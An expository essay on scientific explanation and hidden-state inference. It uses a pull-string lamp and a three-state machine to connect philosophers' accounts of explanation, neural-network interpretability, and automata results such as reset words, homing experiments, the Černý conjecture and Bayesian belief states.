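Robert Cummins thought philosophers had paid too much attention to explaining events. In *Functional Analysis* (1975) he described a different kind of explanation, in which one explains a system's capacity to do something by breaking that capacity down into simpler ones and showing how they combine. For example, a factory can produce cars because each worker on the assembly line can do one small job and the jobs happen in the right order.

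The lamp has the capacity to track whether the number of pulls has been odd or even. One can analyse this into the capacities to hold one of two positions, to change position at a pull, to stay put otherwise, and to show the position as light. The table lists these capacities, so on Cummins's account it explains the tracking capacity without giving a starting state. However, it can't explain the lamp's capacity to change its light at a single pull, because it only states that capacity.

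This treatment helps more with the three-state machine, because its table looks arbitrary. If states A, B and C are numbered 0, 1 and 2, input z adds one to the number, going back to 0 after 2. Input x tests whether the number is 2, input y tests whether it is above 0, and both then reset it to 0. So the machine counts the z's since its last reset, in threes, and reports the results of two kinds of test on that count. Somebody who sees this understands how the machine gets its answers right, but still has to know the count to predict the next answer.

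### Mechanisms and alternatives

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) described a mechanism as a set of entities (a system's parts) and activities (what the parts do), organised so that they regularly lead from starting conditions to final ones. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, illustrate this with protein synthesis. The entities include ribosomes and messenger RNA, and the activities include binding and moving along the RNA. The process starts when the RNA binds and ends when a finished protein is released.

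For the lamp, the entities are the string, the switch, the wires and the bulb. The position of the switch is a starting condition. The table gives the starting and final conditions of each step but not what happens in between, so a mechanist would treat it as a regularity that still needs an explanation. This is compatible with what Cummins says. The table explains how the lamp keeps track of odd and even, and the mechanism explains why the lamp follows the table. (A mechanist can stop there too. Machamer and his colleagues let a description end at whatever level the field in question treats as unproblematic, and for an electrician that may be the switch.)

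The lamp's table fares better as an explanation under James Woodward's interventionist account, in which an explanation shows how the outcome would have been different if someone had changed one of the things it depends on. The table lists such facts. If nobody had pulled the string, the light would have stayed on, and if the lamp had been off, the pull would have lit it.

The neighbour behind the wall can use some of this. When she hears a pull, she knows that the light is now the opposite of what it would have been without the pull, whether it was on or off before. She knows that the pull made a difference, but not whether it made the room lighter or darker.

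With the three-state machine, an observer may be unable to answer such questions even after seeing the output. If the machine receives x and gives 0, she can explain the 0 by Hempel's standard, since the machine must have been in A or B. But she can't tell what it would have given for y, because the output would have been 0 from A and 1 from B. If she began with even odds on the states, she must now give these two answers equal probability, and the machine, which has moved to A, keeps no trace of which is right. She could have answered if x had produced a 1, because the machine would then have been in C, where y also produces a 1.

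Woodward can also say what was wrong with the two derivations that were awkward for Hempel, one from a 1 to the 0 that follows it and the other from state C back to state B. Altering the 1 on its way out of the machine would still leave the next output at 0, and moving the machine out of C would not change its earlier state.

### Has the question changed?

A defender of covering laws can reply that these accounts separate explanation from prediction only by changing what gets explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that quantum theory explains why an atom has a certain probability of decaying, but not why it decays. Because the probability follows deductively from the theory, we would then need no special account of statistical explanation. On this view, Railton gives a good covering-law explanation of the probability, then reports the event without explaining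 it.

The reply is even stronger against Cummins and the mechanists. A capacity is a regularity, and Hempel and Oppenheim already allowed that laws alone can explain regularities. Anyone who can use the table to explain why the lamp keeps track of whether the number of pulls is odd or even can also predict that it will. The same is true of the neighbour's knowledge that a pull made a difference, since she could have predicted that it would.

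The reply seems right for the two deterministic machines. An observer who knows only the rules can predict whatever those rules explain, and needs the state as well to explain or predict a particular output. The rival accounts still add that a derivation may fail to explain because it omits the mechanism or runs from effect to cause. The reply is less convincing for the random switch. If nothing further could ever account for the failed pull, a defender of covering laws has to say that it has no explanation, while Salmon can say that we know everything there is to know about why it happened. It is hard to see what evidence could settle this, since both sides agree on all the probabilities.

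### Complex networks

The choice between explaining an event and explaining a capacity also arises for neural networks. Erasmus and colleagues argue that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but never stops it from being an explanation. They therefore disagree with the many researchers who hold that networks become harder to explain as they become more accurate, because accuracy requires complexity. If an event follows from a law and some observations, it still follows when we replace the law with many more detailed laws that together entail the original one. They say much the same about statistical explanations, Salmon's causal processes, and mechanisms, which remain mechanisms when they have more parts.

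Their example is a network that sorts mammograms into four classes by breast density. Its classifications matched expert assessments 77% of the time in testing and 90% of the time in a clinic. They use Hempel's deductive model to explain an event, such as the network putting a particular image in a particular class. The premises are the weights, the architecture, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class. (They also list the output value, which seems unnecessary because the other premises already determine it.) They use Hempel's statistical model to explain a capacity, such as the network's usual accuracy, and there they cite the training procedure and the training images.

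Their case is weaker for statistical explanation. They say that if a gene mutation did not make a patient's cancer probable enough, the mutation could not explain the cancer. But they also say that when further facts lower an event's probability, the event can still be explained, though less successfully. Hempel would say that there is no explanation if the probability is low enough, so their second claim needs something like Salmon's more permissive standard.

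They also leave out the view that explaining means unifying, which Prasetya (2022) takes up in a reply to them, *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*. Philip Kitcher, who developed this view most fully, held that science explains by deriving many facts from as few patterns of argument as possible. The lamp's table does well by this measure because one short pattern covers every lamp and every sequence of pulls. A list of millions of weights that applies to a single network does not obviously do well, even if every derivation from it is valid.

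The neighbour's problem is a missing premise rather than complexity. Erasmus and colleagues show that adding premises does no harm to an explanation, but somebody who doesn't know which image the network received can't deduce the classification from the remaining premises. The mammogram network keeps nothing from one image to the next, so only the image could be missing. Recurrent networks have a changing state because they feed earlier results back into later steps. Erasmus and colleagues say that one can "unroll" such a network into a separate copy for each step, with each copy passing its result to the next. Unrolling the lamp over four pulls gives four lamps in a row, but we still need to know the first one's starting position.

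### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three things that a person may know about a program:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

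Someone with the lamp's table has functional transparency, and a wiring diagram would add something like structural transparency. Run transparency would require a record of the pulls, the starting position and any faults. The neighbour has the table and hears the pulls, so she lacks only the starting position and a record of any faults, and a wiring diagram would not help her learn either.

Creel argues that a person can have any of these without the others. In one of her examples, cosmic rays can flip bits in the data stored on a telescope carried by a balloon. To find such an error, one has to know about the hardware and the state of the data in that particular run, because studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal it. If something flipped the lamp's state this way, an observer who had been tracking it would be wrong about every later output, although the table would still be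 right about what each pull did.

A complete record of one run does not reveal the algorithm either. When the three-state machine starts in A and receives z, x, z and y, the run uses only three of the nine cells in its table. Creel makes a similar objection to definitions that count a model as transparent if a person can work through the steps from an input to an output. Some programs have one path that is easy to follow, such as the path to an error message, and many that nobody can follow.

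People can often predict a neural network's output, at least by calculation, without understanding the network, which is the reverse of the neighbour's position with the lamp. Creel says that someone with the weights and the input could trace the response of every unit in a smaller network, and so predict how it will classify an image, but still not know why it classified the image correctly or how much each unit contributed.

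### Explaining models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply this missing understanding by studying the inside of trained networks. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) urge them to borrow the coordinated strategies biologists use to discover mechanisms, because studying an AI system piece by piece does not show how it works as a whole.

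Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation its researchers seek. Such an explanation must be about the model, not the software around it, and must refer to things that exist inside the model, trace an unbroken chain of causes, and be falsifiable.

The definition's restriction to the model matters most here. Other software draws the next token from a language model's probabilities, so mechanistic interpretability, on this definition, explains why a token had a probability of, say, 3%, but not why it was drawn. Railton would have added to the explanation the fact that the token was drawn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stop at the probabilities, as the defender of covering laws also wanted to do.

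Their reason is partly historical, since researchers in the field happen to have concentrated on models. They acknowledge that in practice people deal with whole systems, which may use tools, run a model many times or combine several models. Explaining the model alone may then be insufficient. What looks like a feature inside the model might only point to a process elsewhere in the system, so someone with every weight and activation could still be missing part of the state.

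Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the steps of an explanation to match the model's activations at each layer, so correct outputs are not enough. A lamp that counts pulls from 0 to 3, starts again, and lights up on odd numbers would look the same from the outside as the ordinary lamp. The two-state table would predict it perfectly, but they would not call the table a fully faithful explanation.

### Where prediction comes back

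In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask how to choose between competing explanations of the same network. They list "explanatory virtues", which they take to be signs that an explanation is true. One is appeal to general laws, although they don't require explanations to follow Hempel's model. They judge that research on circuits (groups of components that together perform a task) does poorly on this virtue, because it usually describes one circuit at a time without any law about which circuits networks will contain.

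Several explanatory virtues involve prediction. A falsifiable explanation yields testable predictions, and a precise one concentrates its predictions on few possibilities. A fruitful one gives a high probability to data that nobody had when it was proposed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count fruitfulness among the most important virtues, along with simplicity and being hard to adjust after the fact.

None of this requires an explanation to predict each event separately. They measure an explanation's accuracy by the probability it gives to all the observed data together. They split the logarithm of this probability into descriptiveness, the sum of the log probabilities of each observation taken alone, and co-explanation, the remainder. Suppose somebody has recorded ten of the lamp's outputs and knows when the pulls occurred. With logarithms to base 2, the formulas give these values.

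| Explanation | Log-accuracy | Descriptiveness | Co-explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each output is a coin toss | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| The lamp's table, starting state unknown | −1 | −10 | 9 |
| The lamp's table and the starting state | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each output is as unpredictable from the table as from a coin, but all ten together have probability 1/2 under the table and 1/1,024 under the coin, because the unknown starting state determines all of them. Comparing these joint probabilities measures what the table explains when the state is unknown. Learning the starting state improves the explanation but reduces co-explanation from 9 to 0, because the outputs no longer have any uncertainty to share. A high co-explanation score therefore does not always indicate a better explanation.

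### From observations to mechanisms

The states inside a network are not labelled, so researchers have to infer them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on the history of neuroscience to propose principles for getting from measurements to claims about mechanisms. They begin by cautioning that what researchers find depends partly on how they measure it, and that the choice to study single units, circuits or patterns across many units is a hypothesis that may be wrong.

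Hu and colleagues then separate information that is present in a system from information that the system uses. A lamp's bulb is warm when it has been on for a while, so somebody could often tell whether the lamp is on by touching the bulb. But warming the bulb with a hairdryer would not change what the next pull does, because that depends on the state of the switch. They cite research on networks in which how well a piece of information could be read off was not a reliable guide to how much the network's behaviour depended on it.

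Interfering with a part can change the behaviour even if the part does not play the role proposed for it. Cutting the lamp's power cord puts out the light, but the cord does not store the state. Researchers should say what operation they think the part performs, then test that proposal by predicting what follows from it, including which quantities should change after an intervention and which should stay the same.

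The remaining principles concern how the parts depend on one another and what stays constant across different conditions or different networks. One example is an experiment on mice remembering a planned movement during a delay. Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced a region in one half of the brain, which disturbed the activity that carried the plan, but the activity soon recovered. When they silenced the region in both halves, it did not recover before the delay ended. Either half could apparently hold the plan and restore it in the other, so a researcher looking for the state in a single place could have been misled.

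These principles suit a laboratory, where the experimenter chooses the inputs, decides when to interfere, and can often set the state directly. An experimenter can put the lamp's switch in a known position before every pull, and so learn the rules without guessing the state. The neighbour may learn the same rules from the experimenter, but she still has to guess the state because nobody has put the switch in a known position for her.

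## Finding the hidden state of a known machine

An observer who knows a machine's rules, δ and λ, exactly can often work out its state without opening it. Whether she can, and how many steps it takes, depends on what she can observe and whether she chooses the inputs. The neighbour behind the wall hears the pulls but never sees the light. An experimenter with the lamp on a bench chooses every input and reads every output. A guest in the room sees the light while other people pull the string. Mathematicians have been proving results about all three cases since the 1950s.

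### Hearing only the inputs

A reset word is an input sequence that leads to the same state from every starting state. Someone who hears only the inputs knows the machine's current state once she has heard a reset word. In the three-state machine, the single inputs x and y are each reset words.

If no two states of a machine are equivalent, only a reset word can make this observer certain of all later outputs. If the inputs so far do not contain one, at least two states, s and t, are still possible. Because s and t are not equivalent, some input sequence gives different outputs from them, and if that sequence comes next, she can't be sure what the machine will output. She may still be sure of particular outputs, such as the 0 that always follows a z.

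The lamp has no reset word, because two lamps that start in different states will still be in different states after any sequence of inputs. Mathematicians call an input a permutation if it never sends two different states to the same state. When every input is a permutation, as in the lamp or in a counter with no reset button, someone who observes only the inputs can never work out the current state without knowing the starting state. She could do so only if the inputs led to the same state from every possible starting state.

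If she can't choose the inputs, she has to wait for a reset word to appear. Suppose other people send x, y and z to the three-state machine at random, with equal probability. The chance that ten steps pass without an x or a y is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. Longer words take much longer to appear. If a machine has two equally likely inputs and its only short reset word is 20 inputs long, she should expect to wait a million steps or more.

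### How long a reset word has to be

A machine has a reset word exactly when, for every pair of its states, some input sequence leads both to the same state. If this condition holds, the observer can start with all n states as candidates and repeatedly pick two and send the sequence that merges them. Each round reduces the number of candidates by at least one, so only one is left after at most n − 1 rounds. The condition is also necessary, because a reset word merges every pair.

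This argument also limits the length of the shortest reset word. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of states, and the shortest sequence that merges a given pair never passes through the same pair twice, so it has at most n(n − 1)/2 inputs. Reducing n states to one takes at most n − 1 such merges, so a machine that has a reset word has one of at most n(n − 1)²/2 inputs. *Synchronizing Automata* (Szykuła, 2026) describes an algorithm that checks all the pairs in time proportional to n² times the number of distinct inputs. Nobody knows whether a substantially faster one exists.

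The limit from this argument is far from the longest reset words that anyone has found to be necessary. Those come from a family of machines that Jan Černý described. The version with three states, numbered 0, 1 and 2, has two inputs. Input a moves the machine from 0 to 1 and does nothing in the other states. Input b moves it to the next number, and from 2 back to 0. The shortest reset word is a, b, b, a:

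| Inputs so far | States still possible |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0, 1, 2 |
| a | 1, 2 |
| a, b | 0, 2 |
| a, b, b | 0, 1 |
| a, b, b, a | 1 |

Only the input a can merge states, and it can merge only 0 with 1, so the observer has to use b to move two candidate states to 0 and 1. With n states, the shortest reset word has n − 1 b's between consecutive a's and a total length of (n − 1)².

The Černý conjecture, which dates from the 1960s, is that every machine with n states that has a reset word has one of at most (n − 1)² inputs. Volkov (2025), in *List of Results on the Černý Conjecture and Reset Thresholds*, reported that nobody had proved or refuted it as of 11 September 2025, and Szykuła still listed it as open in 2026. Avraham Trahtman posted several claimed proofs, the last in February 2024. That month he wrote to Volkov that he had found an error in it. He died in July and, as far as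 Volkov knows, had not repaired it.

Mathematicians have proved only much weaker bounds. The Pin–Frankl bound, from the 1980s, is (n³ − n)/6, which gives 166,650 inputs for a machine with a hundred states, against the 9,801 that the conjecture allows. Szykuła and then Yaroslav Shitov improved the bound, but only from about 0.1667n³ to about 0.1654n³. Volkov notes that no one has yet proved even a bound proportional to n², although the conjecture does hold for several special classes of machine. One class is machines with an input that, when repeated, cycles through all the states, as z does in the three-state machine.

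Most machines seem to be much easier to reset than the worst case. Szykuła cites a recent theorem by Guillaume Chapuy and Guillem Perarnau that if every transition of a two-input machine is chosen at random, the machine has, with high probability, a reset word of length at most on the order of √n log n. Computer experiments with up to 10,000 states suggest that the log n is unnecessary. But we can infer little from this about devices that people design. The transitions of a lamp or a counter are not random, and these devices are useful because they keep their state.

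An observer who cares about only one output can be certain sooner. Suppose Černý's three-state machine has a bulb that flashes only when an input arrives in state 0. After a single input a, the machine can't be in state 0, so she knows the bulb will stay dark at the next step, although she can't tell whether the machine is in state 1 or 2. Szykuła calls an input sequence that rules out state 0 an avoiding word for that state. In any machine with a reset word and n ≥ 2 states, each state has an avoiding word of at most (n − 1)(n − 2) + 2 inputs, and researchers conjecture that 2n − 2 are enough. For a hundred states, these bounds are 9,704 and 198 inputs.

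### Moore's experiments

An experimenter who sees outputs can do more. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Moore asked what somebody with a machine's complete table could find out about its state by choosing inputs and reading outputs, without opening the machine. (He also considered experimenters without the table, and proved that experiments alone cannot single out an unknown machine.)

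A single output is enough to find the lamp's starting state, but Moore proved that for some machines no single experiment is sure to reveal the starting state, even though an experimenter can tell any two states apart. He compared this to the uncertainty principle in quantum physics, by which measuring one quantity disturbs another.

The three-state machine has this property. If the experimenter already knows that it is in one of two particular states, he can always find out which:

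- Input y gives 0 from A and 1 from B.
- Input x gives 0 from A and 1 from C.
- Input x gives 0 from B and 1 from C.

Now suppose all three states are possible. As long as he sends only z, the machine rotates through its states and outputs 0, so he learns nothing. To learn anything, he must eventually send x or y. If he sends x, the machine outputs 0 and moves to A from both A and B, so no later output can show which of the two it was in. If he sends y, the same happens with B and C, with output 1. Whichever he sends first, two of the three possible starting states give the same outputs from then on. He can't avoid this by adapting his inputs to the outputs, because every output before the first x or y is 0.

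He can still choose which starting state the experiment tests for, because sending z's first changes which starting state puts the machine in C when he sends the x.

| Inputs | Outputs from A | Outputs from B | Outputs from C | A final 1 shows that it began in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| z, x | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | B |
| z, z, x | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | A |

Each experiment answers one yes-or-no question about the starting state. If the answer is no, the other questions can no longer be answered. If the three starting states are equally likely, the experimenter's best guess after any experiment is right at most two times in three. A second copy of the machine in the same starting state would solve the problem. The experimenter could send x to one copy and y to the other, and the two outputs would be 0 and 0 if the starting state was A, 0 and 1 if it was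 B, and 1 and 1 if it was C. Moore called experiments on several copies "multiple" and those on one copy "simple", and his uncertainty result applies only to simple experiments.

However, the x that erased the evidence about the starting state also put the machine in A, so the experimenter can predict what the machine will do from then on, even though they can no longer find out which state it started in.

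### Homing experiments

Moore also proved that every machine without equivalent states has a homing experiment, a choice of inputs after which the outputs reveal the machine's current state. The experimenter doesn't need a reset word, since he can tell the candidate states apart by their outputs even if they never merge. The lamp, for example, has no reset word but has a homing experiment of one step.

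The proof is like the one for reset words, except that the experimenter can now eliminate candidates by observing the machine's output as well as by merging them. While several states are still possible, he picks two and sends an input sequence for which they give different outputs. Such a sequence exists because no two states are equivalent. Whatever the machine outputs, at least one of the two would have output something else, so he can cross it off. The other candidates may have moved to new states, but their number can't have grown. He repeats this until one is left.

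Moore showed that n(n − 1)/2 inputs are enough. This number comes from sorting the machine's states into groups, with two states together if they give the same outputs for every input sequence of length j. For j = 0, all the states are in one group. Each time j goes up by one, at least one group must split, until every state is alone. (If a step split nothing, later steps would split nothing either, and the states still together would be equivalent.) So sequences of length j sort the states into at least j + 1 groups, until every state is alone.

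Suppose k candidates remain. If they were all in one group, the other n − k states could form at most n − k more groups, for a total of n − k + 1. But sequences of length n − k + 1 divide the states into at least n − k + 2 groups. The candidates therefore can't all be in one group, and some sequence of at most n − k + 1 inputs will separate two of them. Eliminating the first candidate takes at most one input, the next at most two, and the last at most n − 1, so the total is at most n(n − 1)/2.

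For the three-state machine this bound is 3, although one x is enough. For a hundred states it is 4,950. Anatoly Karatsuba soon improved the bound to (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 + 1 for the machines that Moore studied, in which the output depends only on the state. That is n − 2 fewer inputs, or 98 fewer for a hundred states. He also showed that some machines need as many inputs as the new bound allows.

The experimenter in this proof chooses each sequence after seeing the previous outputs, so the experiment is adaptive. In a preset experiment, he writes down all the inputs in advance, so they have to work for every possible series of outputs. Such a sequence always exists here too, because each new piece of it can split one set of starting states that have given the same outputs so far, and there can be at most n such sets. Finding the shortest preset sequence is harder. *Shortest Synchronizing Words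 on Product Automata* (2026) reports that deciding whether a machine has a preset sequence of at most k inputs is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. An experimenter who only wants to know the state can use a somewhat longer sequence.

Adapting matters much more when the machine is nondeterministic, meaning that the same state and input can lead to more than one outcome. *Adaptive Homing is in P* (Kushik and Yevtushenko, 2015) considers nondeterministic machines in which the previous state, the input and the output together determine the next state. Such a machine may have no preset homing sequence, and if it has one, the length of the shortest one may grow exponentially with the number of states. But if an adaptive homing experiment exists, an algorithm can construct one in polynomial time, meaning time limited by a fixed power of the number of states.

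### Finding where the machine began

For some machines, an experimenter can find the starting state. Lee and Yannakakis (1994), in *Testing finite-state machines*, studied how hard this is, because engineers who test communication protocols and circuits face the same problem.

Deciding whether a preset experiment exists for a given machine is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Most computer scientists think that no fast general method exists for such problems. Even when a preset experiment exists, the number of inputs it needs can grow exponentially with the number of states.

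Adaptive experiments are far easier. The experimenter must never send an input that takes two of the remaining candidates to the same state with the same output, because he could never separate them afterwards. He can't follow this rule in the three-state machine, because x and y both break it and he learns nothing from z alone. For machines where he can, Lee and Yannakakis gave a polynomial-time algorithm that constructs an experiment of at most n(n − 1)/2 inputs, and no method can guarantee fewer for every machine. Earlier algorithms took exponential time. In later lecture slides, Yannakakis (2006) said that deciding whether such an experiment exists takes at most about dn log n steps, where d is the number of possible inputs.

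Lee and Yannakakis also considered the more modest aim of checking whether the machine began in one particular state. This requires an input sequence whose outputs from that state differ from its outputs from every other state. Each row of the table for the three-state machine gives such a sequence, so the machine has a test for each starting state, but no single test that identifies an unknown starting state. Even the more modest aim can be hard, because deciding whether a given state has such a sequence is also PSPACE-complete.

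The contrast with homing experiments is large. If the machine is deterministic and has no equivalent states, an experimenter can always find the present state with a moderate number of inputs. The starting state may be impossible to find, and where it is possible, an experimenter who has to fix his inputs in advance may need exponentially many. Only the present state matters for prediction. (These numbers are moderate compared with the number of states, but a device with just 40 bits of memory can have about a trillion states.)

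### Watching without interfering

The guest in the room can't choose the inputs, and may see the outputs only imperfectly. She can keep a belief state, which gives a probability to each state the machine might now be in, and update it by Bayes' rule at every step. Write b(s) for the probability she gives to state s. After input i and output o, her new probability for state s′ is

b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) P(o, s′ | s, i) ÷ Σₛ b(s) P(o | s, i),

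where P(o, s′ | s, i) is the probability that a machine in s that receives i will output o and move to s′. In a deterministic machine each of these probabilities is 0 or 1. The update then removes the states that would have given a different output, moves the others along according to δ, and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Take a lamp whose string somebody pulls at every step, and suppose the observer sees it only through a frosted window. She judges correctly whether it is lit 80% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of one another. She begins at even odds. After the first pull the lamp looks lit, so she gives a probability of 0.8 to its being on. After the next pull, but before she looks, this becomes 0.2. Suppose it now looks dark. Then

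P(off) = (0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 0.94.

If it had looked lit again, the two glimpses would have cancelled out and she would have been back at even odds.

Each correct glimpse multiplies the odds in favour of the true state by four, and each mistaken one divides them by four. After eight correct glimpses and two mistaken ones, the odds are 4⁶ to 1, or 4,096 to 1. The odds keep growing in the long run, but she never becomes certain, because any series of glimpses could have come from a lamp in either state.

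### How fast a watcher's uncertainty falls

Computational mechanics studies how much a system's past reveals about its future, and describes the system by the smallest set of states that preserves this information. Travers and Crutchfield (2010), in *Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources*, used it to study an observer who has a correct model of a random source and sees its outputs but not its state. Their sources take no inputs. At each step, a source outputs a symbol and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities.

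One example is the Even Process, which has two states, here called "even" and "odd". In the even state, the source either outputs 0 and stays, or outputs 1 and moves to odd. In the odd state, it always outputs 1 and returns to even. The number of 1s between two 0s is therefore always even. An observer who sees a 0 knows that the source is now in the even state, and from then on she can track its state by counting 1s. If the two outputs from the even state are equally likely, the chance that she has still not seen a 0 is 1 in 32 after ten steps and 1 in 1,024 after twenty.

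Travers and Crutchfield call a source exact if some finite sequence of outputs reveals its state with certainty, as 0 does here. They proved that for every exact source, the probability that the observer still doesn't know the state after L outputs is at most Kαᴸ, where K and α < 1 are constants that depend on the source. For the proof, let w be a revealing sequence. There are a number m and a probability p > 0 such that, from any state, w has at least probability p of appearing within the next m outputs. The chance that w hasn't appeared after r blocks of m outputs is therefore at most (1 − p)ʳ.

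The lamp behind the frosted window is not exact. It matches another of their examples, where somebody flips two differently biased coins in turn and the observer doesn't know which coin came first. *Asymptotic Synchronization for Finite-State Sources* (2010) proves that for such sources too the observer's average uncertainty shrinks exponentially, although it never reaches zero. An even chance between two states counts as one bit of uncertainty. For the frosted lamp, K = 1 and α = 0.8 work, so after twenty glimpses her average uncertainty is at most 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012 bits.

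An observer can trace the path that the source would have taken from each possible starting state, given the observed outputs. Some paths end because they reach a state that could not have produced the next output. Others merge. If two paths never end or merge, one usually makes the observed outputs more probable than the other does, by a ratio that grows roughly exponentially with the number of outputs.

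The theorems hold under several conditions:

- The source has finitely many states and can get from any of them to any other.
- The present state and the next output together determine the next state.
- Any two states give different probabilities to some sequence of outputs.
- The observer has the correct model, and her initial probabilities match how often the source is in each state in the long run.

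The condition that state and output determine the next state is a substantial restriction. Travers and Crutchfield give an example of a source that violates it. In the first state, the source always outputs 1, then either stays or moves to the second. In the second state, it either outputs 1 and stays or outputs 0 and returns to the first. After a 0, the observer knows the source is in the first state. If both options in each state are equally likely, then after one more 1 the two states are equally likely, so she repeatedly finds and loses the state. Travers and Crutchfield left sources of this kind to later work.

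Even perfect knowledge of the state does not make a random source fully predictable. Before the first glimpse of the frosted lamp, the observer gives a probability of 1/2 that it will look lit. After it has looked lit once, she gives a probability of 0.32 that it will look lit again after the next pull. If she knew that it was on, she would give 0.2. More watching cannot improve her predictions beyond this, because she will still misjudge one glimpse in five. Travers and Crutchfield proved that the average uncertainty about the next output falls exponentially to a minimum, which is the average uncertainty of someone who knows the state. For the frosted lamp, it falls from 1 bit to about 0.72.

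### Adding inputs

*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) extends computational mechanics to systems that receive inputs. It describes such a system by an ε-transducer, in which two histories of inputs and outputs belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for future outputs, whatever inputs come next. A finite-state transducer in which no two states are equivalent already fits this description once an observer has seen enough to know its state.

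How fast a watcher finds the state of such a machine depends on who supplies the inputs. If other people send them at random, each with a fixed positive probability and independently of earlier inputs, we can treat each input and its output as a single symbol. This turns the machine into a random source without inputs. The source is exact because a homing experiment exists and its inputs will eventually be sent by chance. If the machine can also get from any state to any other, the theorem for exact sources applies, and the chance that the watcher still doesn't know the state shrinks exponentially. For the three-state machine with equally likely inputs, this chance is at most (1/3)ᴸ after L steps.

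Without such a condition on the inputs, a watcher may never learn the machine's state. If people keep sending z to the three-state machine, she sees only 0s, which she can predict perfectly. But when an x finally arrives, she can't tell whether it will produce a 0 or a 1. An experimenter, who chooses the inputs, would have sent an x at the start.

### Which limits are permanent

If a deterministic machine with n states has no equivalent states, anyone who can choose its inputs and see its outputs needs at most n(n − 1)/2 steps before they can predict every later output from the later inputs. A permanent limit on prediction must therefore come from chance or from limits on what the observer can do or see. The neighbour can't work out the lamp's state as long as she only hears the string, and the watcher who sees only z's can't work out the machine's state as long as nobody sends anything else.

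More observation can't remove the uncertainty that comes from chance. An observer may learn a random source's state as precisely as she likes and still be unable to predict its next output. If the outputs don't show which state the source has moved to, she may not even be able to keep track of the state.

Moore's uncertainty about the starting state is also permanent, but it limits explanation rather than prediction. An observer who sees the three-state machine give 0 for x can predict every later output from the inputs, but no later experiment on that machine will show her whether it had been in A or B.

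## Machines known only from their inputs and outputs

Homing experiments and belief states both start from the machine's table, but an observer of an unfamiliar device has no table and must work out δ and λ from the inputs and outputs. Engineers call this task identification, and call a device that nobody can open a black box. Nizami (2020) notes in *Glanville's 'Black Box'* that Edward Moore compared the restriction against opening the device to the difference between a psychiatrist and a brain surgeon.

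In a chapter of Gómez-Venegas's collection *Frictions* (2023), Thomas Fischer and Andrei Cretu trace part of the idea's history to a meeting at Princeton in January 1945. Somebody there asked Warren McCulloch and another physiologist to imagine two boxes that the Allies had captured from the Germans. Nobody knew what the boxes did. The first had exploded when it was opened, so the physiologists would have to study the second through its labelled inputs and outputs.

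### Memory and the observer

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby thought that people deal with black boxes all the time. His example in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) is a child on a bicycle, who cannot see the forces that hold the metal together but learns to ride because pressing the pedals turns the wheels.

He also considered boxes whose state an observer can only partly see. In his main example, a box has two interacting parts, A and Z, which receive the same input. Part A shows behavior B only when the input is α and Z is in state y. Z is in state y only if the input was μ a step earlier.

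One observer can see both parts. She reports that B appears whenever the input is α and Z is in y, so she needs to know only the present. A second observer cannot see Z. He finds that α sometimes produces B and sometimes doesn't, then keeps a record and notices that B appears whenever α follows μ. He concludes that the box has a memory, which is his substitute for seeing Z, while she says that it has none. Ashby saw no need to take sides, because they are describing different systems, only one of which includes Z.

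The lamp works in the same way. The neighbour behind the wall needs to know its past to predict what it will do, but a guest who can see the light does not.

Ashby said only that an observer "may" be able to make up for a hidden part by looking at the past. In his example, one earlier input is enough. In the three-state machine, the observer has to look back to the last x or y and count the z's since then, and there could be any number of them. The neighbour needs a starting state as well as her record of the pulls.

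Ashby's example shows that we can't say whether a device's behaviour depends on its past until we have said which variables make up its present state. It does not show that memory exists only in the observer's mind. The first observer can ignore the past because Z preserves the one fact about it that matters. If somebody moved Z out of state y just before the α arrived, B would not appear, and the second observer's rule would fail.

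### Trivial and non-trivial machines

Ashby spent much of the 1960s at the Biological Computer Laboratory in Illinois, which the physicist Heinz von Foerster had founded. In *Understanding Understanding*, von Foerster (2003) divides machines into two kinds, trivial and non-trivial. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. His example replaces each of four letters with another, and four trials are enough to find the rule. A non-trivial machine, such as the lamp or the three-state machine, has internal states that change as it runs.

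Nizami describes a simple machine that von Foerster published in 1984, with two states, I and II. If the machine receives the letter S in state I, it outputs 1 and moves to II. If it receives S in state II, it outputs 0 and moves back to I. Sending S repeatedly, starting in state I, therefore produces 1, 0, 1, 0. The letters U, S, A produce 111 if the machine starts in I and 000 if it starts in II.

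Von Foerster held that people can build non-trivial machines from fixed rules but cannot work out those rules from outside or predict what the machines will do. (His printed list of their properties calls them "analytically determinable", which must be a slip, since he goes on to argue the opposite.) He applied the idea to people too, complaining that schools try to make children trivial, so that a child asked "how much is 2 times 3" will say "six" and not "green".

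Each of the machine's two functions is trivial, because δ and λ always give the same result for the same state and input. The whole machine is non-trivial only because each new state feeds into the next step. Nizami's abstract for *Mind and Machine* (2020) describes this as an unpredictable thing emerging from predictable parts. Ashby had written that somebody who has studied each part until she knows its table, and who knows how the parts connect, can predict the whole. The two statements are compatible because Ashby's observer has examined the parts separately, which somebody outside a closed box can't do.

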